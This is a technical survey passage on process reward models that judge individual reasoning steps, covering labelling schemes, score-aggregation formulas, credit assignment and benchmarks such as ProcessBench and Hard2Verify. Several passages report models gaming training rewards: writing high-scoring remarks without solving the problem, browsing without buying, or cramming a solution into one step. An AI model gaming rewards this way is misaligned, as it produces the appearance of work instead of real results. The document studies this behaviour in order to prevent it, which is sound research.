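The Hard2Verify rule is that "Any step that contains or is based on an error is considered incorrect." It comes from Pandit and colleagues' instruction to judges, which Barkallah and colleagues reproduce in full. Pandit and colleagues explicitly reject "error carried forward" marking, in which a student can earn credit for working correctly from a wrong figure. They wanted to match the strictness of mathematics competitions, where full marks require the entire solution to be right.

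The rule is strict, but it does depend on the graph. Step 4 isn't based on the seat count, so it remains correct, and a judge that rejected everything after the first error would wrongly mark it incorrect. The instruction also requires a correct step to be consistent with all previous steps, which causes a problem when a later step repairs an error. If a writer put 170 in step 1 and then silently used the true figure, 180 − 40 = 140, the second line would be true but inconsistent with the first, so the instruction, read literally, would make it incorrect. *VersaPRM* (2025), which uses a different scheme for subjects including law and economics, expressly allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake.

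Most conventions ignore the dependency graph and treat a solution as a sequence of steps. They either mark every step after the first error wrong or leave those steps unlabeled. Zheng and colleagues label only the first error in ProcessBench because they consider the correctness of later steps ambiguous, for example when a solver finds x = 2 instead of x = 3 and then applies valid algebra to the wrong value. That is a good reason to leave steps 2, 3 and 5 of version A unlabeled, but it doesn't apply to step 4, which is correct on any reasonable reading.

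*BioPRM* (2026), a model that checks laboratory protocols, is an exception. Its labels mark each step that contains an error and note whether the fault is in the action, the materials, the settings or the state of the experiment. An error in one step doesn't automatically make later, unchanged steps wrong. If a protocol had two separate mistakes, labels that split it at the first error would record only that error or reject every step after it.

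Labeling schemes also differ in the standard a step must meet. VersaPRM's top category requires a step to be easy to verify, so a true statement that takes a long calculation to confirm counts as bad. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* has a separate verdict, "open", for steps that use a fact without an adequate proof or source, and reserves "flawed" for steps where the judge can point to a definite mistake. A scheme with only two labels has to count such unsupported steps as either correct or incorrect.

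### Human labels and sampled continuations

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used human labels to compare rewarding each step with rewarding only the answer. Annotators read a grade-school problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, then marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The researchers applied prefix correctness, labelling every step before the mistake "correct" and every step from there on "incorrect". In version A, one mark at step 1 would produce five "incorrect" labels, including one for the cost of hire.

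The researchers also trained a judge without human step labels by giving every step the label of the final answer. Its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. The researchers thought this might be specific to the simple problems they used.

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a much larger set of about 800,000 human labels on steps from 75,000 solutions to competition problems. Labellers gave each step one of three ratings:

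- Positive (+1) means that the step is correct and reasonable.
- Neutral (0) means that the step is ambiguous, for example because it is subtly misleading or is a poor suggestion that is still technically valid.
- Negative (−1) means that the step is incorrect or unreasonable.

The neutral rating let the researchers postpone deciding how to treat unclear cases, since a user can later count them as either positive or negative. To get more information from each label, they mostly showed people solutions that their current judge rated highly but ended in a wrong answer. Every such solution contained at least one mistake that the judge had missed.

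Supervision in PRM800K stops at the first incorrect step. Lightman and colleagues did this partly to allow a fair comparison with judges trained on whole solutions. For a wrong solution, both kinds of label show that a mistake exists, and step labels add only the position of the first one. Stopping there also kept the labelling effort similar, because finding the first mistake is enough to show that a solution is wrong. But the labels therefore contain no examples of a correct, independent step after an error, so they don't teach a judge how to score one.

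In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labellers with N sampled continuations from each step, using N = 8 in their main experiments. If K of the continuations reach the correct answer, the soft label is K/N, which estimates q_t. The hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. They trained their judge on hard labels because these needed no changes to standard training software.

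A step can easily get a positive hard label even if the model rarely recovers from it. If each continuation has an independent chance q of success, the step gets a 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. When q is 10%, the chance of a positive label is 57% with eight continuations and 81% with sixteen, so extra sampling makes a positive hard label easier to get. For soft labels, extra sampling reduces the random error. If q is 0.5, the standard deviation of K/N is about 0.18 with eight continuations and 0.125 with sixteen.

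Neither label measures the current step alone. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) applies the method to a problem in which a model had to calculate 3x, then 2y, then their sum. The model got 3x wrong and 2y right. The second calculation doesn't use the first, but a continuation from that point follows both results. If it uses the wrong value of 3x, it will get the wrong sum, and the correct calculation of 2y will receive a low score. Step 4 of version A would have the same problem.

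One remedy is to score the change in q_t. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the success rate after each step with the rate before it. Step 4 could then earn a positive label, because it leaves the chance of success roughly where it was. But if no continuation from the previous step succeeded, the method requires a success rate of at least 0.5 for a positive label, so an independent step after a fatal error probably still wouldn't earn one. The researchers checked 450 of these labels by hand and changed 46, or about 10%.

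Zhang and colleagues tested how much the source of the labels matters by training three judges: one on continuation labels for 860,000 solutions, one on a language model's verdicts for the same solutions, and one on about 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K. The judge trained on human labels was best at finding the first error in ProcessBench, with an average score of 56.5 out of 100, followed by those trained on the model's verdicts (46.5) and continuation labels (40.1). For best-of-8 selection the order reversed, although the scores were within about a point of each other. This fits what the labels measure, since selection is scored only on whether the final answer is right.

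They then kept only the solutions where the continuation labels and the language model agreed on the position of the error. About 40% of the solutions remained, and a judge trained on these matched one trained on all of the language model's labels. In their first experiments, they had also deleted every step after the first one labelled wrong, because the validity of later steps "becomes irrelevant". That may be sensible for a judge that only has to find the first error, but it prevents the judge from learning how errors spread.

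### Newer sources of labels

Several methods from 2026 try to correct continuation labels. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, first address wrong steps that get credit because a continuation repairs them. A language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly revises the step. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In version A, an attempt that said "12 × 15 is actually 180" would no longer count in favor of step 1, but the check might miss an attempt that used 180 without mentioning the correction.

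Xie and colleagues compared the labels with the human ones in PRM800K. The hard labels matched on 61% to 67% of steps before correction and 67% to 71% after, depending on the model that generated the solutions. The check doesn't fix the labels of correct steps that lose credit because of later failures. To deal with these, the researchers trained a judge, replaced labels that differed greatly from its predictions, and trained again. This helped their judge find errors in ProcessBench, but it relies on the judge being right more often than the label when they strongly disagree.

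Li and colleagues address the random error from small samples with a judge that predicts a probability distribution for q_t instead of a single value. The distribution is described by its expected success rate and its concentration, which is high when the judge is confident. The judge is trained to make the observed count, K successes out of 16, likely under its distribution. Selection among 16 solutions improved by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model. However, the judge still estimates eventual success, so it can confidently give a high score to a step that is wrong but repairable.

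Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without both human labels and correct answers. They insert a plus sign after each step of a solution up to some point, then a minus sign, and ask how natural a language model finds the result. If p_t⁺ and p_t⁻ are the probabilities that it gives to a plus or minus after step t, the score for a first error at step j is:

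S(j) = log p_1⁺ + … + log p_(j−1)⁺ + log p_j⁻

A five-step solution has six candidates for the location of the first error, one for each step and one for no error. The researchers train a judge to favour high-scoring candidates. They score several solutions together because language models tend to judge better when they can compare cases. They had to correct for the combined score becoming very high just because every solution had its error at the same position. The trained judge was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at identifying the first error than the same language model scoring solutions one at a time. The score for an error at step j leaves out the steps after j, although those steps affect the scores of competing later candidates.

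Software can supply exact labels in domains with strict rules. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, generated almost a million labelled steps from planning problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a solver moves discs between pegs. A planning program finds the shortest solution and gives each possible action one of five rewards:

| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
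| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Forces the solver to return to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Allowed, but not part of any shortest solution | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest solution | 1 |

Adding these data to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd improved the resulting judges, especially outside mathematics. The scale combines validity and usefulness, so an action can obey every rule and still earn only 0.25. The data also provide little information about inherited errors. The program tries both good and bad actions at each position but always continues with the best one, so every action it labels follows a history without mistakes.

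Step labels can also come from proof-checking software. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics, and marks the first step that isn't justified. A sound step can fail the check if it is translated badly. In one example, a sound step was labeled an error because the translation gave a theorem's name in a form that the software's library didn't accept. The judge trained on these labels also flagged an earlier step than the human annotators did in many ProcessBench solutions, and the number of such cases rose from 158 to 379 during training. The researchers suspect that a difference in conventions is the cause, but they haven't tested this. Their labels reject any step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity.

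## Turning step scores into one score

A step-level judge gives a list of scores, but choosing between two solutions usually requires a single number for each. Several formulas turn the list into one number, and they can give completely different results for the same solution. The table applies six of them to version A of the hall problem, where the only native error is in step 1. A score of 1 means a step passes, 0 means it fails, and n is the number of steps.

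| Formula | How it works | Local-validity labels: 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Prefix labels: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the scores and divide by n | 0.8 | 0 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 0 | 0 |
| Product | Multiply the scores | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | Take the nth root of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Last step | Take the final score | 1 | 0 |
| First error | Divide the position of the first error by n | 0.2 | 0.2 |

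With local-validity labels, the last-step formula gives version A full marks, because $540 follows from $1,040 and $500. The mean gives it 0.8, and would give the same score to a solution whose only mistake was in step 5. With prefix labels, the mean depends on where the first mistake is, because it equals the share of steps before that mistake. It is 0 for version A and 0.8 for the solution with the mistake in step 5. The minimum, the product and the last-step score always agree under prefix labels, because once one label is 0, all later labels are 0.

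### What the formulas assume about dependence

Most judges give decimals, not just 0 or 1. Suppose that each score is the probability that a step is right. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that the whole solution is right is:

Pr(all right) = Pr(step 1 right) × Pr(step 2 right | step 1 right) × … × Pr(step n right | steps 1 to n − 1 right)

The product is exact, even when steps depend on each other, if each factor is the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps are right. If the factors are unconditional probabilities, the product is exact only if errors are independent.

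For twenty steps scored at 0.95 each, the product is about 0.36. If the scores are conditional, that is the correct overall score. If they are unconditional, the correct score could be anything from 0 to 0.95. It is 0.95 if every solution is either entirely right or entirely wrong, and 0 if every solution contains exactly one error, which is equally likely to be in any of the twenty steps.

The hall problem shows how the unconditional product can be too low. If a writer gets 12 × 15 wrong one time in ten and makes no other mistakes, steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 each have the right result 90% of the time, and step 4 always does. Multiplying these figures gives 0.66, but the chance of an entirely right solution is 0.9, because the product counts the same risk four times. Conditional probabilities avoid this. Once step 1 is right, the other steps are certain to be right, so the product is 0.9 × 1 × 1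 × 1 × 1 = 0.9.

The minimum also gives 0.9 here. It equals the chance that the solution is sound if the least reliable step fails whenever any other step does, and is too high otherwise. The mean gives the expected share of correct steps, however the steps depend on each other, but not the chance that the solution is sound. A judge that estimated prefix correctness would give 0.9 at all five steps. Its last score would already be the chance that the solution is sound, and multiplying all five would give 0.59, which is too low.

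Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, built a judge around the chain rule. At each step it estimates h_t, the probability that the solution goes wrong there, given that it hasn't gone wrong before. The overall score is the product of 1 − h_t over all the steps. A solution "goes wrong" when it reaches a point from which it no longer arrives at the right answer, so by this definition version B never goes wrong, despite its two native errors. When the judge picked from 32 attempts at competition problems by a small model, 56.6% of its choices were right, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary process reward model trained on the same data. With eight attempts it did slightly worse than the ordinary model.

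The best formula therefore depends on what the judge learned to estimate. Judges trained on sampled continuations estimate the chance of eventual success. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue against multiplying these estimates, because the estimates depend on each other, and recommend using only the last one, which covers the whole solution. In their tests, the last-step score worked best for these judges, while the product and minimum worked better for judges trained on human labels or a language model's verdicts.

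Two earlier studies found much the same. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that the last-step score did poorly for judges trained on the human labels in PRM800K and much better for judges trained on continuation labels. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) also found the last-step score best for a judge trained on continuations. With only that score, the judge works like an outcome reward model, but it beat an actual one. The paper suggests that training on steps may help mainly by improving what the model learns internally, rather than by providing separate step scores for later use.

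### Sensitivity to length

Five steps scored 0.95 each multiply to 0.77, and ten steps scored 0.96 each multiply to 0.66. The product favours the shorter solution, even though each step of the longer one has a higher score. This is reasonable if the scores are accurate conditional probabilities, since ten steps offer more chances to go wrong, but not if the longer solution is the same argument cut into smaller pieces and the judge hasn't raised its scores enough to offset the extra steps. The geometric mean adjusts for length and ranks the longer solution higher.

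In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) tested how much this matters. Each problem had a pool of 32 solutions. Zheng deleted one step from a solution, had the judge score the shortened copy, replaced another solution in the pool with the copy, and checked whether the top choice changed. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, so it tends to raise the product even if it leaves a gap in the argument. The top choice changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of seven judges and two benchmarks, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. These differences ranged from 0.7 to 26.7 points, and three of them could be due to chance.

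The choice of formula barely affected accuracy. With a judge from the Qwen family, the product and the geometric mean picked different solutions for 216 of 500 competition problems, but got 372 and 369 right, respectively. On 500 grade-school problems, they picked different solutions for 121, and both got 447 right. These figures cover only final answers, so they don't show which formula picks better reasoning. In *Grounding the Score* (2026), which tests judges on problems with images, the geometric mean was the best or close to the best of five formulas, again measured by final answers.

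### How false alarms add up

A rule that rejects a solution if any step fails also collects the judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly rejects a fraction f of correct steps, and its checks are independent, the share of sound solutions that it rejects is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on solutions with a median of 13 steps and measured a false-alarm rate of 10.4% per step. If false alarms were independent, a judge with that rate would flag at least one step in 1 − 0.896^13, or about 76%, of sound 13-step solutions. To keep that figure below 10%, the judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% per step.

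Real checks aren't independent, because the same judge makes all of them on the same text. A judge that misreads the question may reject half the steps of one solution, then accept every step of an easier one. If it rejected 52% of the steps in a fifth of sound solutions and none in the rest, its average rejection rate would still be 10.4%, but it would flag only about 20% of the solutions. At the same average rate, a judge that rejected either every step of a solution or none would flag 10.4%. If the rejected steps were instead spread across solutions more evenly than chance would spread them, the share flagged would rise above 76%.

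Mittal and Arike tested only one step of each solution, so their results don't show how alarms cluster. When o4-mini instead read each solution in one pass and looked for an inconsistent step, it flagged 40.4% of the sound solutions. That is a different task, so the difference between 40% and 76% doesn't measure dependence.

False alarms matter less when scores are only used to rank solutions, because a judge that is equally harsh on every candidate leaves their order unchanged. But a longer solution gives the judge more steps to wrongly reject, so the minimum and the product of the step scores both tend to favour short solutions even when they are no better.

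### Training a judge on the weakest link

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a judge using the idea behind the minimum. Under their rule, called prefix correctness, once a prefix (the solution up to some step) contains an error, it stays wrong however the solution continues. A complete solution is then wrong exactly when at least one of its prefixes is wrong.

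The judge learns from final answers, without step labels. After each step t, it outputs p_t, the probability that the solution so far contains an error. A formula combines these values into one error probability for the whole solution, and training adjusts the judge to make that probability match whether the final answer was wrong.

The obvious formula is the highest p_t, but this failed in early experiments. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so the judge could succeed by making one good prediction at the end, and it gave uninformative values everywhere else. Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted sum:

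overall error probability = w_1 p_1 + … + w_n p_n

w_t = e^(p_t/α) / (e^(p_1/α) + … + e^(p_n/α))

Prefixes that look worse get more weight, but every prefix gets some. A small α brings the result close to the maximum, and a large α brings it close to the plain average.

Jia and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, if α is small enough, the best solution to the training problem is to label every prefix correctly. Their main experiments, however, use α = 1, which is closer to averaging. Consider a five-step solution with its only error in step 5, and a judge that gives the correct scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. With α = 1, the overall error probability is only 0.40, so training will push the judge to raise the four scores that were already right. With α = 0.1, it is above 0.999. They chose α = 1 because it did best on one of the four parts of ProcessBench. They found that larger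 values helped on harder problems, where errors are common, and hurt on grade-school ones.

Their judge scored 40.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench overall, compared with 38.1 for the best rival that also used no human step labels. With a smaller underlying model, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. When choosing among 8 to 64 attempts at competition problems, the judge averaged 55.2%, one point above the best rival. These gains are real but modest. The judge that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels had already scored 56.5 on ProcessBench.

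Part of the shortfall may come from solutions like version B, where the judge takes the right answer to mean that no prefix was wrong. In a separate test, Jia and colleagues replaced the answer labels with human verdicts on whether the solution contained any error. With α = 0.2, the method came close to a judge trained on full step labels.

Their selection experiments also multiply the step scores. Under their own rule, each score already covers every step up to that point, so the product counts an early error again at every later step.

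The rule that a solution stays wrong doesn't suit writers who correct themselves. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, give each step two probabilities: a_t, that it breaks sound reasoning, and b_t, that it repairs faulty reasoning. If g_t is the probability that no unresolved error remains after step t, then:

g_t = g_(t−1) × (1 − a_t) + (1 − g_(t−1)) × b_t

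Suppose g falls to 0.1 after the step "12 × 15 = 170", and the next line corrects the product to 180. If that line introduces no new error and its repair probability b_t is 0.8, g rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. If b_t is always 0, the formula reduces to the chain-rule product.

Gan and colleagues removed repair from their judge. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.9% in beam search, where the judge repeatedly picks the most promising partial solutions to extend. The score on ProcessBench fell less, from 65.8 to 64.5, as expected, because that benchmark only tests whether a judge finds the first error. Even with repair, g_t covers the whole solution so far, so independent steps such as step 4 of version A still get a low score after an error.

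### Credit up to the first error, and credit from a graph

In reinforcement learning, the formula also determines which steps the model learns to repeat. Training usually credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. If valid steps earned +1 and invalid ones −1, version A would total +3 despite its wrong answer, and adding more valid but pointless steps would raise the total further.

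In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that training with summed credit collapsed almost immediately. The model learned to write high-scoring remarks about how to approach a problem without solving it. They instead credited each step with the lowest reward from that step onwards, and gave no credit to steps after the worst one. In version A, step 1 would get −1 and the others 0. With this change, training on step scores did about as well as training on final answers, in roughly 30% as many training steps. The method still treats all steps after the worst one alike, whether or not they depend on the error.

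Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a dependency graph instead. Its points are the requirements of a task, with arrows from each requirement to those that presuppose it. In a shopping task, the size and scent of a lotion depend on having picked a lotion, but the price limit doesn't. A language model reads the finished attempt and marks where each requirement is met, broken or repaired. Software then calculates the progress after each action:

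progress = (1/M) × (S_1 w_1 + … + S_M w_M)

M is the number of requirements, and S_i is 1 if requirement i is met and 0 if not. The weight w_i is 1 unless a requirement that i depends on is broken, in which case it is e^(−λd), where d is the number of arrows from the nearest broken requirement to requirement i. Each action earns the change in progress it causes, up to a cap.

For the five results of version A with λ = 1, the formula gives step 1 no credit and step 4 full credit. Steps 2, 3 and 5 are one, two and three arrows from the error, so they get 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. The overall score is 0.31. With λ = 0 it is 0.8, the same as the mean of the local-validity labels. With an infinite λ, only step 4 gets credit and the score is 0.2. Choosing λ is like deciding, as an exam marker, how much credit to give for correct working from a wrong figure.

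The formula counts only the nearest error, so a second error closer to a later step can increase that step's weight. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this odd consequence. Version B, with native errors in both of its first two steps, scores 0.30, only slightly less than version A.

Before building the graph, Chen and colleagues tried a simpler reward. The same language model found the first wrong action in a failed attempt, and the actions before it earned credit. They compared the same training method with and without this extra credit.

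| Task | How its requirements relate | Result of first-error credit | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: household chores in a text-based world | Ordered chain | Success rose by 3.2 points | Learned much as it would with graph credit |
| WebShop: buying a specified product | Mostly independent, and all needed | Task score fell by 42 points | Browsed correctly but didn't buy |
| Search-R1: answering questions by searching documents | Searches that lead to an answer | Success fell to 0% | Gave no answer in 96% of attempts |

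In a chain, everything after an error depends on it, so the first error is a good place to stop giving credit. The two failures came partly from the missing graph and partly because first-error credit rewarded correct browsing or searching whether or not the model finished the task. Graph credit alone had a similar problem on Search-R1, where the model searched repeatedly without answering. Graph credit beat the comparison method, by 41.6% to 39.5%, only after Chen and colleagues added a reward for committing to an answer. They ran the first-error experiments under earlier settings and offer them as motivation, not as a matched comparison with the graph.

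In a better test of the graph itself, Chen and colleagues kept the language model's marks and changed only the arrows. On WebShop, they replaced the graph with a chain in the order in which the attempt met the requirements, so an error reduced the credit for everything after it. Success fell from 63.2% to 49.0%. A separate training run with the graph reached 63.0%, so the drop is less likely to be due to chance in one run.

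On ALFWorld, a moderate discount for work that depended on an error gave the highest success rate. Success was 90.2% with λ = 0, 94.3% with λ = 0.5, 91.4% with λ = 1 and 84.2% with an infinite λ. Denying such work all credit (infinite λ) was worse than ignoring the dependence (λ = 0). The work may still contain something worth learning, or a milder discount may limit the damage when the language model wrongly marks a requirement as broken. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

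### Tying rubric items to steps

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* gives credit to individual steps without a graph. The researchers first measured how poorly a single reward matches the steps in about 1,000 solutions by a small model. In solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right. One reward for the whole solution would encourage those wrong steps and discourage those right ones.

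Their rubrics list expected moves, known pitfalls, and optional extras such as checking the result by another method. Items of each type share a fixed total equally: +0.8 for moves, −1 for pitfalls and +1 for extras. The judge names one step for each item. If a rubric for the hall problem had four expected moves and two pitfalls, each move would be worth +0.2 and each pitfall −0.5. Version A could then lose 0.5 at step 1 for bad multiplication and still gain 0.2 at step 4 for the cost of hire.

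The training method adds up the points for each step and compares the total with those for the same-numbered step in other attempts at the problem. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the result to a separate reward for the right answer. A step that every attempt handles equally well therefore has no effect on training.

Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 72.5%, compared with 69.0% for a method that turned rubric scores into one reward per solution. On AIME 2025, the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%, but that is a change from only 10 of 29 attempts to 14 of 30. Without the comparison between attempts, accuracy fell to 56.8% and the model began putting its whole solution into a single step.

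That comparison assumes that steps with the same number do similar work. If one writer starts with the seats and another with the cost of hire, a multiplication of seats is compared with a calculation of charges. The rewards also don't reflect which steps use which results. A penalty applies only to the step the judge names, so whether step 2 of version A loses points for its wrong figure depends on how the rubric item is worded and how the judge reads it.

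## Checking step-level judges against human labels

Researchers usually validate a step-level judge in two stages. First, human experts label the steps of some solutions, and the researchers check how often the experts agree. Then the researchers compare the judge's verdicts with the labels the experts agreed on. The first stage matters because a judge isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a label that experts would dispute.

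### How often experts agree

Finding the first mistake in a competition-level solution is hard even for specialists. Zheng and colleagues recruited experts for ProcessBench who had to pass an exam. The experts still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded the solutions on which three annotators never agreed, about 30% of the total.

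Among the solutions kept in ProcessBench, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the correct grade-school solutions but only 66.7% of the flawed ones. On Omni-MATH the figures were 80.1% and 47.8%. Some of this gap arises because agreeing about a flawed solution requires naming the same step. Including the discarded solutions, the first three annotators probably agreed on a little under half of everything they saw. ProcessBench therefore covers the cases that experts can settle, and judges may do worse on the rest.

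The labels in PRM800K met a looser standard. Pisano and Navigli note that its annotators only had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time, and infer that up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong. The 75% threshold was a minimum for each annotator, so the real share of wrong labels is probably lower.

Raw agreement also looks better than it is when most steps are correct. Two annotators who each called 84% of the steps correct at random would agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

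kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two annotators agreed on 85% of the steps, kappa would be only 0.44.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

A judge's accuracy has the same weakness. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 6,216 solutions with an average of 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 were wrong. A judge that passed every step would be right about 84% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, was right 85.1% of the time.

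*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge behind that figure recognized 95.4% of the correct steps but only 30.7% of the wrong ones, a false-acceptance rate of 69.3%. Benchmarks for step-level judges now usually measure accuracy on correct and wrong items separately, then combine the two into a score that penalizes low accuracy on either.

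### ProcessBench and its F1

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to math problems: 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The judge must give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there isn't one. On a flawed solution, it gets credit only for naming the exact step. For a process reward model, the researchers take the first step with a score below a threshold as the model's answer.

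The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones:

F1 = 2 × A_flawed × A_correct / (A_flawed + A_correct)

Llama-3.3-70B, for example, correctly identified the step with the error in 31.0% of the flawed OlympiadBench solutions and found no error in 94.1% of the correct ones. Its F1 is 2 × 31.0 × 94.1 / (31.0 + 94.1), or about 46.7, while the ordinary average is about 62.6. A judge that always answered "no error" would have an F1 of 0. Elsewhere, F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so F1 scores aren't always comparable.

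In the first tests, in late 2024, the Math-Shepherd judge averaged 31.5 over the four sets, GPT-4o averaged 61.9 and OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9. Process reward models did especially badly on hard problems. One from Skywork scored 70.8 on GSM8K but only 21.0 on Omni-MATH. By 2025 the best process reward model, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen's judge, averaged 78.3.

Several 2026 papers use ProcessBench to compare small trained judges, which score lower than o1-mini did in 2024. Gan and colleagues' judge with repair probabilities scored 65.8, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge averaged about 73 in Agrawal and colleagues' tests. These scores are a poor guide to the best performance now possible, since a leading 2026 model would very likely beat o1-mini.

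### PRMBench and its mixed labels

To build PRMBench, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o add eight kinds of error to correct solutions from PRM800K. They also included a ninth category of correct alternative solutions. Five volunteers checked 10% of the cases and found over 92% of the changes reasonable.

The main score, PRMScore, combines two F1 scores, one for finding correct steps and one for finding wrong ones. The published results fit a simple average of the two. If so, a judge that passed every step would score about 46, which makes the top scores look less impressive. The best models in early 2025, o1-mini and a Gemini 2.0 model, scored 68.8. Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 cases, and experts might do better. In 2026, Agrawal and colleagues reported a best score of 68.2 for their trained judges.

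PRMBench labels some true steps as wrong. Two of its eight fault categories are redundancy and circular reasoning, and a redundant step can be valid. The Qwen judge from the accuracy example caught 3.5% of the steps labeled wrong in the redundancy category and 16.3% in the circular reasoning category, but 43.3% in the category for contradicting established facts. The judge's low overall rate is therefore partly due to a disagreement about what a judge should reject.

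An example from Song and colleagues shows how this affects the steps after an error. The solution needs a product of sines, but the altered version proposes using the formula for a sum of sines. The next three steps state that formula and apply it correctly, and a later step correctly notes that it doesn't help. All four are labeled "wrong". The labels seem to mark the whole detour, whether or not each step follows from its premises.

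Scores on PRMBench were also a poor guide to how well a judge chooses between solutions. Math-Shepherd's judge had a PRMScore of 47.0, yet it picked a right answer from eight attempts slightly more often than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which scored 65.5. The rank correlation between PRMScore and selection accuracy was −0.05 across seven judges on two sets of problems, and 0.28 across 13 judges on four sets. The judges' selection accuracies were within a few points of one another, so chance could easily have changed their order.

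### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to test judges on mistakes that strong models make naturally. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems. Most of the solutions are to open-ended questions, so a judge can't rely on a memorized answer.

Annotators labelled 1,860 steps in more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. Reviewers then checked the labels in three rounds, which should catch many mistakes. But reviewers who can see an existing label may be inclined to accept it, so these checks don't measure how often independent experts would agree.

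The annotators marked 58% of the steps correct, but a much smaller share of solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, got over half its steps right but produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72.

The table gives results from 2025 and uses the same kind of harmonic mean as ProcessBench. Each judge's three scores all come from its verdicts on individual steps.

| Judge | Is each step right? | Does the solution contain an error? | Where is the first error? |
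|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 70.9 | 83.3 | 57.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 11.9 |

Every judge was better at detecting an error than at locating the first one. The two gpt-oss models detected errors almost equally well, but the smaller one was 7 points worse at locating the first error.

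The weakest judges failed because they accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy and F1 together imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 58.0 on ProcessBench but scored 2.5 on this benchmark when asked directly to find the first error. The best process reward model fell from 78.3 to 37.3 between the two benchmarks. Harder problems and subtler mistakes probably explain much of the drop, but this benchmark also has a stricter standard, which counts a step as wrong if it relies on an inadequately supported claim.

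The wording of the task also affected scores. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly for the first error, it scored 69.7, compared with 75.7 when they derived the answer from its verdicts on every step. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B did better when asked directly, scoring 45.2, compared with 33.6 from its step verdicts.

Pandit and colleagues also concluded that checking a solution tends to be easier than writing one. They compared the share of steps a model got right with the share of its own steps it later judged correctly, and the second was nearly always higher. That is a low bar, because a judge that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right, making the two shares equal. The result shows that these judges nearly always beat automatic approval, but not how much easier checking is than writing.

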